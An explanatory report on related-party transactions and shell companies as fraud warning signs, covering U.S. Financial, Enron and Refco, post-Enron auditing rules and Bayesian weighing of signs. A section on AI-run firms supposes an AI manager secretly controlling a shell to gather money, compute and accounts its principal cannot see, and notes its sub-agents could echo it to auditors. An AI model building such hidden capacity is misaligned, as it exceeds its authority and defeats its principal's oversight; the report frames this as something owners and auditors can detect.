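# Related-party transactions and shell companies as warning signs in firms run by AI

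## Related parties, shell companies and firms run by AI

A related-party transaction is a transfer of money, goods, services or obligations between a firm and a person or entity with close ties to it, such as an owner, a director or a sister company. Auditors treat an undisclosed one as a warning sign, meaning that it makes misconduct more likely without proving it. Other warning signs include a company with no visible business, a payment that returns to the payer by a roundabout route, and a new subsidiary that nobody can explain. Auditors learned to watch for these signs from frauds such as the one at Enron, a US energy company whose managers used hidden affiliates to mislead investors before it collapsed in 2001.

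In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, began running small businesses. An agent that can agree contracts and pay bills has many of the means those managers had. The old warning signs may therefore help an owner find out whether an AI running a firm is gathering money, accounts or companies that the owner cannot see.

### One person on both sides of a deal

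Company law treats a registered company as a person in its own right. It can own a building, owe a debt and sign a contract in its own name. Lawyers usually trace this principle to the English case *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), but according to *The Mythology of Salomon's Case*, they disagree over whether the judges established it or only confirmed it.

Two later cases in Oxford University Press's *Chapter 2 Interactive key cases* show how far the separation goes. In one, the sole director and majority shareholder of a company signed an employment contract with it. He died at work and the insurer refused to compensate his widow, but the contract was binding because a company can make contracts with the people who own and run it. In the other, a man transferred his timber to a company, insured the timber in his own name and lost it in a fire. He had no claim because the timber belonged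 to the company. But courts set the separation aside where a company is a sham, or where someone uses it to escape a contractual duty. Otherwise, a person who controls two companies can sign a binding contract on behalf of both.

### The terms

Suppose a baker named Hall owns all the shares of two companies, a bakery and a mill, and the bakery buys its flour from the mill.

The mill is a **related party** of the bakery. The main international rule is *International Accounting Standard 24 Related Party Disclosures* (2009), from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes accounting rules for much of the world outside the United States. The New Zealand edition, XRB's *NZ IAS 24 Related Party Disclosures* (2009), gives the full list of related parties. The list includes anyone who controls the firm, has significant influence over it or belongs to its key management, along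 with that person's close family. It also includes other companies in the same group and any company that one of those people controls. Hall and her husband are therefore both related parties of the bakery. Two firms are not related merely because they share a director, and a supplier is not related merely because the firm depends on it. A transaction between related parties counts whatever the price, even if the mill gives the bakery flour for free.

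The mill and the bakery are also **affiliates** because Hall directs both, which puts them under **common control**. US securities rules define control as the power to direct an entity's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting shares, by contract, or otherwise" (*Form and Content of and Requirements for Financial Statements*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations). If Hall sold her shares in the mill but kept a contract that let her run it, the two companies would remain affiliates.

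**Consolidation** means adding a controlled entity's accounts to its parent's and removing the dealings between them. Suppose the bakery company buys the mill, which then sells $50,000 of flour to the bakery and $200,000 to other customers. The group's accounts include the $200,000 and leave out the $50,000, since a group cannot earn money by selling to itself. As long as Hall owns the two companies separately, neither is the other's parent, so there is nothing to consolidate. Readers of the bakery's accounts then depend on a note disclosing the relationship, the amounts and any unpaid balances.

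A deal is at **arm's length** if unrelated parties would agree to the same terms. AUASB, Australia's auditing standard-setter, describes a willing buyer and a willing seller who act independently and pursue their own interests. Buying flour at the price the mill charges other bakers would meet this test. A licence to use the Hall family's recipes would be harder to judge, because nobody else buys one. PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, notes in its related-party standard, *AS 2410*, that outside routine deals, managers may be unable to tell whether unrelated parties would have made the deal at all. IASB lets a firm describe its terms as arm's length only if it can back up the claim.

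A **shell company** is a registered entity with no significant assets or operations. Someone might register one for a café they may open some day, and give it only a mailing address. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in *Use of Form S-8, Form 8-K, and Form 20-F by Shell Companies* (2005), also counts a company that holds any amount of cash but has no real operations and only nominal other assets. The SEC declined to set a figure for "nominal" because a figure would be easier to evade. It had already seen promoters put assets into an empty company to avoid an older definition, then take them back after a merger.

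Buyers in a hurry can also get a shelf company, which a dealer registered earlier and kept for sale. *Incorporating the Illicit* (2024) identified 296 online suppliers of shelf companies, even though anyone can now form a new company online within minutes.

A **special-purpose vehicle** (SPV) is an entity set up for one narrow purpose. If Hall set up a company to own a new oven and owe the loan that paid for it, that company would be an SPV. A bank may sell thousands of car loans to an SPV, which issues bonds to pay for them and repays the bondholders as the drivers repay their loans. An SPV can therefore hold substantial assets, and the SEC excluded issuers of such asset-backed bonds from its definition of a shell company.

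The **beneficial owner** is the human being who ultimately has ownership or control. Open Ownership's *Response to the FATF consultation on draft amendments to Recommendation 25*, a transparency group's submission to the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, uses the term "natural person" for this human being. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FinCEN (2018), gave banks the example of "Allan", who owns 30 percent of a bank's customer through his stake in another company. The customer's share register would show the other company, but the bank still has to identify Allan.

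### Ordinary reasons for these arrangements

Most related-party transactions are lawful and routine. The IASB calls related-party relationships a normal feature of business. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, adds in *ISA (UK) 550* (2025) that many related-party transactions may carry no higher risk of misstatement than similar transactions with unrelated parties.

Owners split their affairs among companies for practical reasons. A developer puts each building in its own company so that a lawsuit over one cannot reach the rest. A lender may prefer to finance a single asset, kept separate from the borrower's other debts. A group that sells in Germany may want a German company to file German tax returns. A licence to sell insurance or alcohol often belongs to one named company, which the owners then keep separate from their other businesses. Another company may hold the group's patents and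 license them to its affiliates. Most shell companies are also legitimate. FinCEN's *Potential Money Laundering Risks Related to Shell Companies* (2006) lists legitimate uses such as holding shares or intangible assets and making mergers easier.

Researchers have two rival theories of why related parties trade with each other. One is that it is cheaper than dealing with strangers. The other is that insiders use such trades to manipulate earnings or take money from outside shareholders. *Related-party transactions* (El-Helaly, 2018), a review of the research, found support for both. Many studies link these deals to inflated earnings and lower firm value, but they mostly report associations and do not convincingly show that the deals caused the harm.

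A new company on the register is, on its own, very weak evidence of wrongdoing, because new companies are so common. According to FinCEN's 2006 advisory, Americans formed more than a million limited liability companies in 2004 alone.

### An invoice from a hidden affiliate

Now suppose Hall hires a manager to run the bakery, and the manager secretly controls a company called Crest. Crest invoices the bakery $48,000 for "demand forecasting, April to June".

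The bookkeeper compares the invoice with the contract, and the price and dates match. A forecasting report is on file, so Crest seems to have done the work. The bank statement shows $48,000 going to an account in Crest's name. At the end of the year, the auditor writes to ask Crest whether it billed and received that sum, and a signed reply confirms both.

Every document in the file is genuine. Crest exists, the contract binds it, and its officer signed the letter. But the manager agreed the contract for the bakery, arranged the invoice and the report on Crest's side, and told Crest's officer how to answer the auditor. The checks establish that the documents agree, but agreement is good evidence only when the documents come from people with separate interests.

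Suppose, for illustration, that a false charge gets past any single check one time in ten. If independent parties supplied the contract, the invoice and the confirmation, the charge would get past all three checks one time in a thousand. If one controller supplied all three documents, the second and third checks would add almost nothing, and the charge would still get through close to one time in ten.

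A suspicious auditor who looked Crest up might still learn little. FinCEN described office packages that give a shell a street address, a business licence, an office staffed during working hours and a telephone line with a receptionist. Other services supply nominee directors, whose names go on the public record instead of the controller's, and nominee signatories, who open bank accounts and pass on the controller's instructions without revealing who gave them.

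The auditor needs to know who controls Crest, and usually starts by asking the bakery's management for a list of its related parties, even though management has the most reason to leave Crest off. PCAOB lists other sources, including tax filings, lawyers' invoices and shareholder registers, so El-Helaly goes too far in calling management the auditor's sole source. PCAOB also requires auditors to test whether the list is complete and, if they find signs of a missing party, to do more than question management.

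### When the manager is an AI

An **AI-run firm** is a business in which an AI agent makes the day-to-day decisions on spending, contracts and hiring. The **AI manager** is the agent or group of agents that makes these decisions. The **principal** is the person or company that the AI manager acts for and must answer to. One example is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop described in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Its AI manager is an agent named Luna, which chooses the products and sets the prices, and its principal is Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs' businesses use a lead agent with sub-agents for tasks such as procurement and logistics. Such a team counts as one AI manager.

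The legal definitions fit an AI manager badly. The US securities rules in eCFR, as they stood in August 2026, define a "person" as an individual or one of several kinds of organisation, and a computer program is neither. An AI manager therefore cannot be an affiliate or a beneficial owner under those rules, but it can have the power to direct a company's affairs, which is how they define control. Here, common control includes one AI manager directing two companies. An ownership register could list the right human for each company without showing that the same AI was making the decisions at both.

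### Three purposes of concealment

If an AI manager ran the bakery with Hall as its principal and secretly directed Crest, the paperwork for the $48,000 would look the same whatever the payment was for. The payment's purpose would be clear only from what happened to the money next.

The $48,000 forecasting fee might come back to the bakery. Crest spends it on bread that it does not need, and the bakery records a sale. This is a circular payment, meant to make the bakery's results look better. Sales rise by $48,000 at once. Profit also rises if the bakery books the fee as an investment and spreads the cost over four years. Leaving aside the cost of the bread, the first year then shows $48,000 of income and $12,000 of expense, a gain of $36,000. This misleads anyone who relies on the accounts, such as a bank considering a loan.

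Someone with a stake in Crest might instead keep the $48,000 and spend it, in which case the purpose is to take value from the owner. When controlling shareholders do this to minority shareholders, researchers call it tunnelling. The PCAOB's auditing rules cover both purposes. They require the auditor to consider whether the parties to a large, unusual related-party deal made it to falsify the accounts or to conceal the theft of assets.

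The remaining possibility, and the one at issue here, is that the money stays in Crest, where the AI manager can use it to rent computing power, open another account or pay a contractor. The result is **hidden capacity**, which means money, computing power, accounts, contracts or legal entities that an AI manager can use and its principal does not know about. The bakery's results look slightly worse, but nobody has necessarily become richer, and the forecasting report may even be good.

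This could be classed as theft, since Hall has lost the use of $48,000. But a fraud investigator can usually look for someone who gained, through a bonus, a house or a higher share price, and here there may be no such person. The size of the loss is also a poor guide. Financial reporting concentrates on what is "material", which the US rules in eCFR tie to what an average prudent investor ought reasonably to know. A few thousand dollars of computing time would rarely be material at a large firm, but a principal might care about it a great deal.

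An AI manager can have hidden capacity without bad intent. For example, it might open a second payment account because the first one stopped working, and never mention it.

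## U.S. Financial, Enron and Refco: how hidden affiliates deceived investors, 1970 to 2005

Executives at U.S. Financial, Enron and Refco kept losses and debts out of their firms' accounts by using other companies that they controlled or could count on to cooperate. In each case, someone had a record that could have exposed the scheme before investors lost their money.

### U.S. Financial: buyers without money

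U.S. Financial (USF) was an American property developer and lender that joined the New York Stock Exchange in December 1970. Under its chief executive, Robert Walter, it met its announced growth targets partly through sham sales. Accounting Series Release 153, a February 1974 ruling on USF's auditor (reprinted in SEC, 1976), describes these sales one by one.

A developer earns a profit when it sells a building for more than it cost, provided the buyer takes over the risk of owning it. If the developer promises to cover the buyer's losses, or supplies the buyer's money, it still bears the risk and has earned nothing.

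In August 1970 USF sold three properties to Burnham Management for $5.4 million and recorded a profit of $550,000. An addendum to the contract guaranteed Burnham against any loss from owning them. Soon after the end of the year, Burnham asked USF to take the properties back or find other buyers, as Walter had privately agreed it could. USF found two buyers, but both were nominees acting for USF, and one paid with USF's money. The auditor, Touche Ross, had a copy of the addendum but failed to examine it.

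That December, USF sold other properties to Grubb & Ellis, an independent real-estate firm, and leased them back for two years. It then sold the lease to a man named Gribben for $855,000 and recorded the whole sum as income. Gribben's cheque was dated 31 December 1970. On 4 January USF paid Gribben $855,000, supposedly for his share in the contracts to manage the properties, although he had never owned a share. The circular payment cost Gribben nothing and added $855,000 to USF's income for 1970.

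Touche knew about the January payment. USF's executives said the deals met everyone's tax objectives, without specifying any, and stated in writing that Gribben was independent. Touche accepted this and did not ask Grubb & Ellis whether Gribben had any part in the management contracts.

Gribben reappeared in 1971 as the owner, on paper, of a company called TSL. USF had sold the Palm Springs Mobile Country Club to another developer in exchange for property, and it could not record a profit on a swap. So USF had the developer resell the club to TSL at the same price, $5.75 million, and then recorded a profit of $1.9 million, although it had in effect sold the club to itself. Walter had advanced $375,000 towards TSL's down payment. Touche had TSL's balance sheet, which showed that TSL had acquired all its assets from USF and owed all its debts to USF.

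The warning sign is a buyer with no funds of its own. An auditor can look for this in the buyer's balance sheet and in any payments from the seller to the buyer around the date of the sale, and Touche had both kinds of record.

The deception in the largest sale was harder to detect because the buyer's cash came from a real bank. On 27 December 1971, USF sold several mobile-home parks to Coastal Land Corporation for $19.2 million and recorded a profit of about $3 million. Coastal paid $1.9 million in cash, which it had borrowed from Union Bank. Walter had secured the loan with 80,000 of his own USF shares, but the documents named a company that acted for him as the guarantor.

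Touche suspected that USF was behind the down payment and asked Coastal's owner to confirm that nobody at USF was "directly or indirectly involved". He wrote back that USF's officers "were not directly involved". Touche talked to him and then accepted the reply, even though it omitted "indirectly". The lawyer for the guarantor refused to say who owned it, and Walter signed a false statement that nobody connected with USF had guaranteed Coastal's debts. Touche never asked Union Bank, which held the shares. The SEC thought that a direct question to the bank would probably have revealed Walter's part in the loan.

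USF's dismissal of another audit firm was also a warning. USF had dismissed Touche in October 1971 and hired Haskins & Sells, then dismissed that firm in January 1972 and rehired Touche the next day. USF's audit committee reported that one reason was a potential disagreement over income that USF's partners had paid in cash, using money USF had lent them. Touche received a copy of this report before it approved the 1971 accounts.

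USF's managers had deliberately deceived Touche, but the SEC held that this did not excuse the auditors. It ruled that, besides collecting documents about a deal, they had to find out whether managers, or people acting for managers, were involved, and who had provided any guarantee the buyer had. Touche neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC censured the firm and barred its San Diego office for a year from taking on new clients that would file with the SEC. An auditing standard on related parties followed in July 1975, according to PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 18* (2014), which lists Enron and Refco among the scandals that led to its own stricter rules.

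### Enron: Chewco and the 3% rule

Enron spent heavily in the 1990s on projects that would take years to pay off. More borrowing would have put its credit rating at risk, and new shares would have reduced its earnings per share. Its managers therefore placed many investments, along with the debt that paid for them, in entities that Enron did not consolidate. A committee of Enron's directors later investigated the entities run by Enron employees and reported its findings in *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002).

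Enron could leave an SPV out of its accounts only if an independent owner controlled the SPV, invested at least 3% of its capital, and kept that money at risk throughout. An SPV with $100 million of capital therefore needed only $3 million from an outsider and could borrow the other $97 million, even with Enron's guarantee. But the $3 million did not count if someone had promised the outsider that the money was safe.

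Chewco failed this test. In 1993 Enron formed an investment partnership called JEDI with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. The two shared control, so Enron kept JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. In 1997 CalPERS agreed to leave for $383 million, so Enron needed another independent partner to keep the debt off. Andrew Fastow, later Enron's chief financial officer, proposed to run the new partner, Chewco, himself. Lawyers told him Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, took the job instead because he was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply.

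No outsider would invest, so Enron and Kopper put together $383.5 million from three sources:

- Barclays, a British bank, lent $240 million, which Enron guaranteed.
- JEDI itself advanced $132 million.
- Chewco's owners contributed $11.5 million, almost exactly 3%.

Kopper supplied only about $125,000 of the owners' contribution. Barclays lent the other $11.4 million to two companies behind Chewco, under documents that let the bank call the money a loan while Enron called it equity. Barclays then demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI provided, so that part of the money was no longer at risk. Even if the remaining $4.9 million counted as outside equity, it was only 1.3% of the total.

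Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001. Including Chewco and JEDI added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 and reduced its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $405 million. Kopper and a friend who had taken over part of his stake received more than $10 million from Enron on their $125,000 investment.

A letter dated 30 December 1997, signed by Kopper and an Enron officer, set out the $6.6 million deposit. Anyone at Enron who checked the 3% calculation against that letter would have seen the problem. The head of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, testified that his firm had not known about the deposit. Yet Andersen's working papers show that it knew of the larger payment from JEDI that funded the deposit, and that it had traced cash payments to JEDI's records. Powers and colleagues could not find out how far the tracing went. They also could not tell whether carelessness or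 self-interest caused the failure to meet the 3% test, since Enron itself had every reason to meet it.

### LJM: the finance chief on both sides

In 1999 Fastow, by then chief financial officer, set up two partnerships, LJM1 in June and LJM2 in October, to do business with Enron. He managed both while keeping his job at Enron. Over the next two years the partnerships made more than 20 deals with the company.

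Enron's board approved these affiliates knowing about the conflict of interest, and Enron's public filings mentioned them. But the filings did not disclose the size of Fastow's financial interest, and they stated without any apparent basis that the terms were reasonable compared with deals between unrelated parties. The board relied on Enron's chief accountant and chief risk officer to review each deal, and both men interpreted that duty narrowly. Salon (2002) reported the committee's finding that in at least 13 deals, Enron's negotiators worked under Fastow, directly or indirectly.

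Near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, Enron sold stakes in seven assets to the partnerships. It bought back five of them after the reporting period closed. The partnerships profited on every one, even where the asset seems to have lost value. An ordinary buyer would have lost money on such an asset, which suggests that the risk stayed with Enron. The committee found some evidence that Enron had agreed in advance to protect the buyer from loss in three of these deals, though it acknowledged that some of the repurchases might have innocent explanations.

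Fastow's personal gains were clearest in early 2000, when Enron ended a contract with LJM1 on terms that the committee estimated cost Enron more than $70 million. Shortly before, Fastow and several other Enron employees had bought into LJM1's side of the deal through a partnership called Southampton. Fastow's family foundation put in $25,000 and received $4.5 million about two months later. Ben Glisan, an Enron accountant who was working on the company's behalf in deals with LJM2, put in $5,800 and received about $1 million. In total, Fastow made at least $30 million from the LJM partnerships.

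The warning sign in this case is a **manager with an interest in the counterparty**. Enron's board knew of Fastow's interest and had assigned one of its committees to review his pay from LJM. But the board did not ask how much he was earning until October 2001, after press reports. The termination agreement named Southampton as the owner of the entity on the other side. Enron's chief accountant signed it, and none of the staff the investigating committee interviewed had noticed that the owner had changed.

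At least one executive says he objected. Jeffrey McMahon, Enron's treasurer, told the committee that he took serious concerns about LJM to Jeffrey Skilling, the company's president, in March 2000. He produced talking points that he said he had written at the time. According to McMahon, Skilling learned that Fastow was pressuring Enron's own negotiators. Skilling remembered important parts of the conversation differently.

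### The Raptors: insurance paid in Enron's own shares

Enron owned stakes in young companies and had to report every rise and fall in their value as profit or loss. It wanted to lock in its gains with hedges, which are contracts under which someone else bears the loss if an investment falls in value. Many of the stakes were too large and too hard to sell for an outsider to hedge them at a reasonable price, so in 2000 Enron created four special purpose vehicles (SPVs), the Raptors, to hedge them. Three of the Raptors relied on Enron's own shares, or contracts to receive them, to cover Enron's losses.

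Suppose a firm owns a stake in a start-up and gives an SPV $100 of its own shares. The SPV agrees not to sell the shares for three years, so the two sides value them at only $65, and the SPV signs a note promising to pay the firm that amount. The SPV now has shares with a market price of $100 and a debt of $65. It can use only the $35 difference to insure the firm's stake in the start-up.

The start-up then loses $20 of its value. What the SPV can pay depends on the firm's share price.

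| Firm's share price | Value of the SPV's shares | Left after the $65 debt | Paid towards the $20 loss | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $100 | $35 | $20 | $0 |
| Down 20% | $80 | $15 | $15 | $5 |
| Down 35% | $65 | $0 | $0 | $20 |

An outside insurer would owe $20 in every row. If the share price holds, the firm reports a $20 loss on the start-up and a $20 gain on the hedge, so its profit does not change. But the $20 comes from shares the firm gave away, so its shareholders still bear the loss. If the share price falls by 35%, the hedge pays nothing. A falling stock market is likely to pull down both the start-up and the firm's shares, so the hedge tends to fail when the firm needs it.

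Accounting rules generally forbid a company from counting a rise in its own share price as profit. The Raptors let Enron use the value of its shares to offset losses it would otherwise have reported.

The first Raptor, created in April 2000, held Enron shares and share contracts with a market value of about $537 million. Enron calculated that it could absorb $217 million of losses, made up of the $187 million discount on the shares and the $30 million LJM2 had invested to meet the 3% rule. But the organisers had agreed that the SPV would not begin hedging until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. Enron paid the SPV $41 million for the right to sell it Enron shares at a fixed price. Once LJM2 had recovered its investment with a profit, it had little reason to care whether the hedges worked.

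In the second half of 2000 the Raptors supplied more than 80% of Enron's reported pre-tax profit, $532 million out of $650 million. Then the investments and Enron's share price both fell. By March 2001 two of the Raptors could not cover what they owed, and Enron faced a charge of more than $500 million. Just before the quarter ended, Enron moved contracts for more than $800 million of its own shares into them, apparently without telling the board. This delayed the loss by about six months. Enron closed the Raptors in September, and on 16 October it announced a $544 million after-tax charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

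Enron's own analysts had found the flaw in hedging with company stock before Enron created the Raptors. In 1999, Enron hedged its shares in an internet company, Rhythms NetConnections, through an LJM1 entity backed by Enron stock. Vincent Kaminski, who led Enron's research group, says he advised against the deal at the time, although his superior does not remember this. In February or March 2000, Kaminski's group calculated a 68% chance that the entity would be unable to pay. In April, Enron created the first Raptor, another hedging entity backed by Enron stock.

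Presentations to Enron's board left out the $41 million condition. A board committee heard in May 2000 that Andersen was "comfortable" with the plan. The same committee also heard that the plan carried a risk of "accounting scrutiny". Andersen was in a better position than the directors to object, but its accountants had helped to design the Raptors.

### Refco: a debt that vanished at every reporting date

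Refco was a New York broker of derivatives and currencies. From the mid-1990s, it lost several hundred million dollars on its own trading and on customers who could not repay it. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against Refco's chief executive, Phillip Bennett, he had these losses transferred to RGHI, a company he partly owned and later owned outright. Refco recorded the money as a debt owed by RGHI instead of reporting losses. The debt at one point exceeded $1 billion.

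From at least 1998, Refco hid a large debt owed to it by its chief executive's own company. The debt would have alarmed anyone who saw it in the accounts, but a balance sheet shows only what a company is owed on a single day, and Refco arranged for somebody else to owe the money on that day.

In May 2005, for example, a Refco subsidiary lent $450 million to an outside firm six days before the quarter ended. The outside firm lent the same amount to RGHI, which used it to pay down its debt to Refco. On 31 May, Refco's books therefore showed a loan to an unrelated firm. Around 6 June the parties reversed the loans, and RGHI owed Refco the money again. Bennett signed a guarantee that Refco would repay the outside firm if RGHI did not. In most of these arrangements, the only cash that moved was the outside firm's fee.

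Accounting Today's *The troublesome loans that brought down Refco's chief* describes a $325 million loan in February 2002 through a firm called Liberty Corner. The firm borrowed at 1.8% and lent at 2.8% for one week, earning a fee of about $62,000 with no risk. Other participants included hedge funds that were clients of Refco, and BAWAG, an Austrian bank.

At first Refco did this only at the end of its financial year, in February, but from May 2004 it did so every quarter. In August 2004 the investment firm Thomas H. Lee Partners and its co-investors bought 57% of Refco, and in August 2005 Refco sold shares to the public. Its accounts for February 2005 showed nothing owed by its owners and about $150 million of equity. RGHI actually owed Refco about $525 million. The SEC calculated that if Refco had deducted this debt, its equity would have been about minus $375 million.

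The warning sign at Refco was **deals clustered at the ends of reporting periods**. U.S. Financial had closed its sale to Coastal four days before the end of the year, and Enron had sold assets to LJM just before its quarters closed. Honest companies also hurry to finish sales before a deadline, so the timing is weak evidence unless the deal is undone soon afterwards, as it was every time at Refco.

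Refco's published accounts covered only the chosen dates, so readers could not have seen the pattern. The outside firm could have truthfully told an auditor that it owed Refco $450 million on 31 May. But Refco's internal ledger for a week earlier or later would have shown RGHI as the debtor. The outside firm also held the matching loan to RGHI and Refco's guarantee. The interest that Refco recorded on RGHI's debt was another clue, because RGHI would have had no interest to pay if it owed nothing.

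Several people had some of these records. The law firm Mayer, Brown, Rowe & Maw drafted the 2002 loan documents, which set out two loans of the same amount, for the same week, with Refco's guarantee. When Refco needed a head of internal audit before selling shares to the public, Bennett appointed someone who had kept RGHI's books and knew about the loans. An independent examiner, Joshua Hochberg, later reviewed the work of Refco's professional advisers for the bankruptcy court. The publication CFO reported that he concluded Refco's estate had plausible negligence claims against Mayer Brown and two accounting firms, Grant Thornton and Ernst & Young.

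News of the debt broke on 10 October 2005, two months after the share sale. Bennett's lawyer told a bail hearing that Bennett had repaid $430 million with a loan secured on all his Refco shares, according to The New York Sun's *Ex-CEO of Refco Arrested, Faces Fraud Charges*. Refco filed for bankruptcy on 17 October.

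## Auditing rules after Enron and how well the warning signs predict, 2002 to 2025

After Enron collapsed, American rule-makers changed the test for which entities a firm must include in its accounts, and in 2014 they rewrote the rules on how auditors look for related parties. Researchers have studied whether firms with related-party transactions have less reliable accounts. On average they seem to, but the link comes mostly from certain deals with insiders, and it is too weak to identify a fraudulent firm.

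### From a 3% test to a test of control

Enron's managers knew from the 3% rule exactly how much outside money they had to arrange for Chewco. The figure also has little to do with who runs an entity or who would lose money if it failed.

In January 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, introduced a different test for entities that could not finance themselves without outside support. A firm had to consolidate such an entity if it would bear most of the expected losses or receive most of the expected gains, even if it owned no shares. In 2009 FASB put more weight on control, and a firm must now consolidate an entity if the firm has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results and a potentially significant share of its losses or gains. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) adopted a broadly similar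 test in 2011.

Enron had guaranteed most of the money that Chewco raised, and an Enron employee ran Chewco. Under the later tests, Enron would probably have had to include Chewco in its accounts even if an independent investor had put in a few million dollars more. But accountants can apply a test of control only to entities they know about, so the auditor has to find any that managers hide.

### Whom the auditor must ask

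US auditors had followed much the same rules on related parties since 1975. The PCAOB adopted a stricter standard, AS 18, on 10 June 2014, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules Relating to Auditing Standard No. 18* (2014). It applied to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2014 and was later renumbered AS 2410. *Economic Consequences of Auditing Standards*, a working paper, reports that AS 18 replaced guidance with compulsory steps. Auditors must now judge how a firm accounted for its related-party transactions as well as whether it disclosed them, which was the main focus of the old rules.

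Suppose the bakery in the earlier example had listed its shares, so that AS 2410 governed its audit. Its flour purchases from Hall's mill are common knowledge, but nobody knows that its manager controls Crest, the company that bills it for forecasts.

The PCAOB requires the auditor to start by asking management for each related party's name, location, size and ownership, and about any changes since last year. The auditor must also ask what the firm bought from or sold to each one, why it chose a related party over an unrelated one, and whether anyone bypassed or waived the usual approval. The manager can still leave Crest off the list, but that now means giving a false answer to a direct question, and other people may contradict it.

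The auditor must put the same questions to others in the firm who are likely to know. The PCAOB suggests the staff who start, process or record such deals, their supervisors, internal auditors, in-house lawyers, and the heads of compliance and human resources. The bakery's bookkeeper may remember that the manager always wanted her to pay Crest the same day. The auditor also asks the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, what they understand about the important related-party deals and whether any of them is worried about one. Enron's treasurer says he took his concerns about LJM to the company's president. Under the present rules, an auditor would have good reason to interview someone in his position.

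These interviews all take place inside the firm and are useful because employees have their own memories and interests. In an AI-run firm, the AI manager's sub-agents may start, process and record every payment, so their answers might add little to the AI manager's.

### What the auditor must test

The auditor then tests each transaction that the firm has to disclose or that poses a significant risk of misstatement. This means reading the contract, comparing it with what people said about its purpose, and checking who approved it and whether it was an exception to the firm's policy. If the related party owes the firm a significant sum or has given a guarantee, the auditor must judge whether it could pay, using evidence such as its audited accounts or tax returns. At U.S. Financial, such a check would have shown that the buyer, TSL, could not pay on its own.

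The PCAOB also requires auditors to examine balances between companies in a group as of the same date. Otherwise, if one company closed its books in December and another in March, the group could lend the same $1 million to each just before its closing date, and both would appear to have the cash.

Managers sometimes state in the accounts that a related-party deal was at arm's length, as Enron's managers did about its deals with LJM. If the auditor cannot find enough evidence for the statement and the managers refuse to change it, the auditor has to issue either a qualified opinion or an adverse one, in which the auditor states that the accounts as a whole are not fair. The same rule applies if the statement begins with "management believes that".

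None of these tests would expose Crest, because Crest is not on the list. To check the list, the auditor must read the minutes of directors' and shareholders' meetings, among other things. An appendix to AS 2410 gives examples of deals that may be signs of a hidden related party, and several of them match what happened in the earlier frauds.

| Sign in the appendix | What it may conceal | Earlier case |
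|---|---|---|
| The seller supplies the buyer's money | No outsider has really paid | Walter's advance towards TSL's down payment |
| Two parties pay each other similar amounts | The income is a circular payment | Gribben's $855,000 |
| The seller later buys back what it sold | The risk never left the seller | Enron's sales to the LJM partnerships |
| The parties make a deal just before a period ends and undo it soon afterwards | The balance sheet holds good for only a few days | Refco's loans |
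| A firm gives an unusual guarantee | The guarantor bears a risk that seems to belong to someone else | Refco's promise to repay the outside lender |

Other signs in the appendix include interest-free loans, loans to borrowers who cannot repay, free use of a building, and prices far from market prices. Another is a middleman who buys cheaply from the firm and resells to the real customer at a higher price without doing anything useful.

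The appendix also lists records that may reveal a hidden party, including tax filings, shareholder registers, life insurance policies the firm has bought, the names of its pension trustees, whistleblower reports and executives' expense claims. At the bakery, an expense claim for a taxi to Crest's office might be enough to start an inquiry.

If the auditor establishes that the manager controls Crest, PCAOB requires these steps:

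1. Ask management about Crest and about any other dealings with it.
2. Work out why nobody disclosed it.
3. Promptly tell the rest of the audit team and any other auditors who need to know.
4. Decide whether to search for more transactions with Crest.
5. Put the transactions that matter through the tests already described.
6. Reassess the firm's controls and the risk of misstatement, and consider whether the silence points to fraud or another illegal act.

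The auditor must also report the discovery to the audit committee. The reason for a failure to disclose matters because the failure may be a simple mistake, as the accounting firm MNP points out.

Auditors in many other countries follow ISA 550, the international standard, or a national version of it. India's version, reproduced by TaxGuru, builds on the country's general standards for assessing risk, responding to it and detecting fraud. ISA 550 requires auditors to treat any significant related-party transaction outside the normal course of business as a significant risk. AS 2410 gives auditors more room to judge the risk, but it also requires them to run the basic tests on ordinary transactions that the firm must disclose.

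Critics doubted that new rules would help. *Deficiencies in Auditing Related-Party Transactions*, based on 43 SEC enforcement actions against auditors, attributes audit failures more to a lack of scepticism and care than to gaps in the standards of the time. The U.S. Financial case fits that view, since Touche had the revealing documents and did not follow them up. El-Helaly describes research by Beasley and colleagues on SEC fraud cases, which found that auditors often did not know about the related party or appeared to help the client obscure the deal. Compulsory steps may help auditors discover a related party, but they are less likely to stop auditors from helping a client obscure a deal.

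### How much one sign should change an auditor's mind

An auditor who sees one of these signs needs to know how much more likely fraud has become. That depends on how common fraud is, and on how much more often the sign appears in fraudulent firms than in honest ones. Bayes' rule combines the two:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds of fraud before the auditor sees the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the share of fraudulent firms that show the sign divided by the share of honest firms that show it.

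Suppose that 2% of firms commit fraud, and that a warning sign appears in 60% of fraudulent firms and 30% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is then 2. The prior odds of fraud are 2 to 98, so the posterior odds for a firm with the sign are 4 to 98, a probability of about 4%.

| | Fraudulent firms | Honest firms | All firms | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 120 | 2,940 | 3,060 | 3.9% |
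| Without the sign | 80 | 6,860 | 6,940 | 1.2% |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2.0% |

The sign appears in most of the frauds, but 96% of the firms that have it are not fraudulent.

A rarer sign can be far more useful. Suppose a sign appears in 20% of fraudulent firms but only 0.5% of honest ones, making it 40 times as common among the fraudulent firms. In a group of 200 fraudulent and 9,800 honest firms, 40 fraudulent firms and 49 honest ones would have the sign, so a firm with it would have a 45% chance of being fraudulent. An auditor who relied on this sign alone would miss four frauds in five, but would have a strong reason to investigate any firm that showed it.

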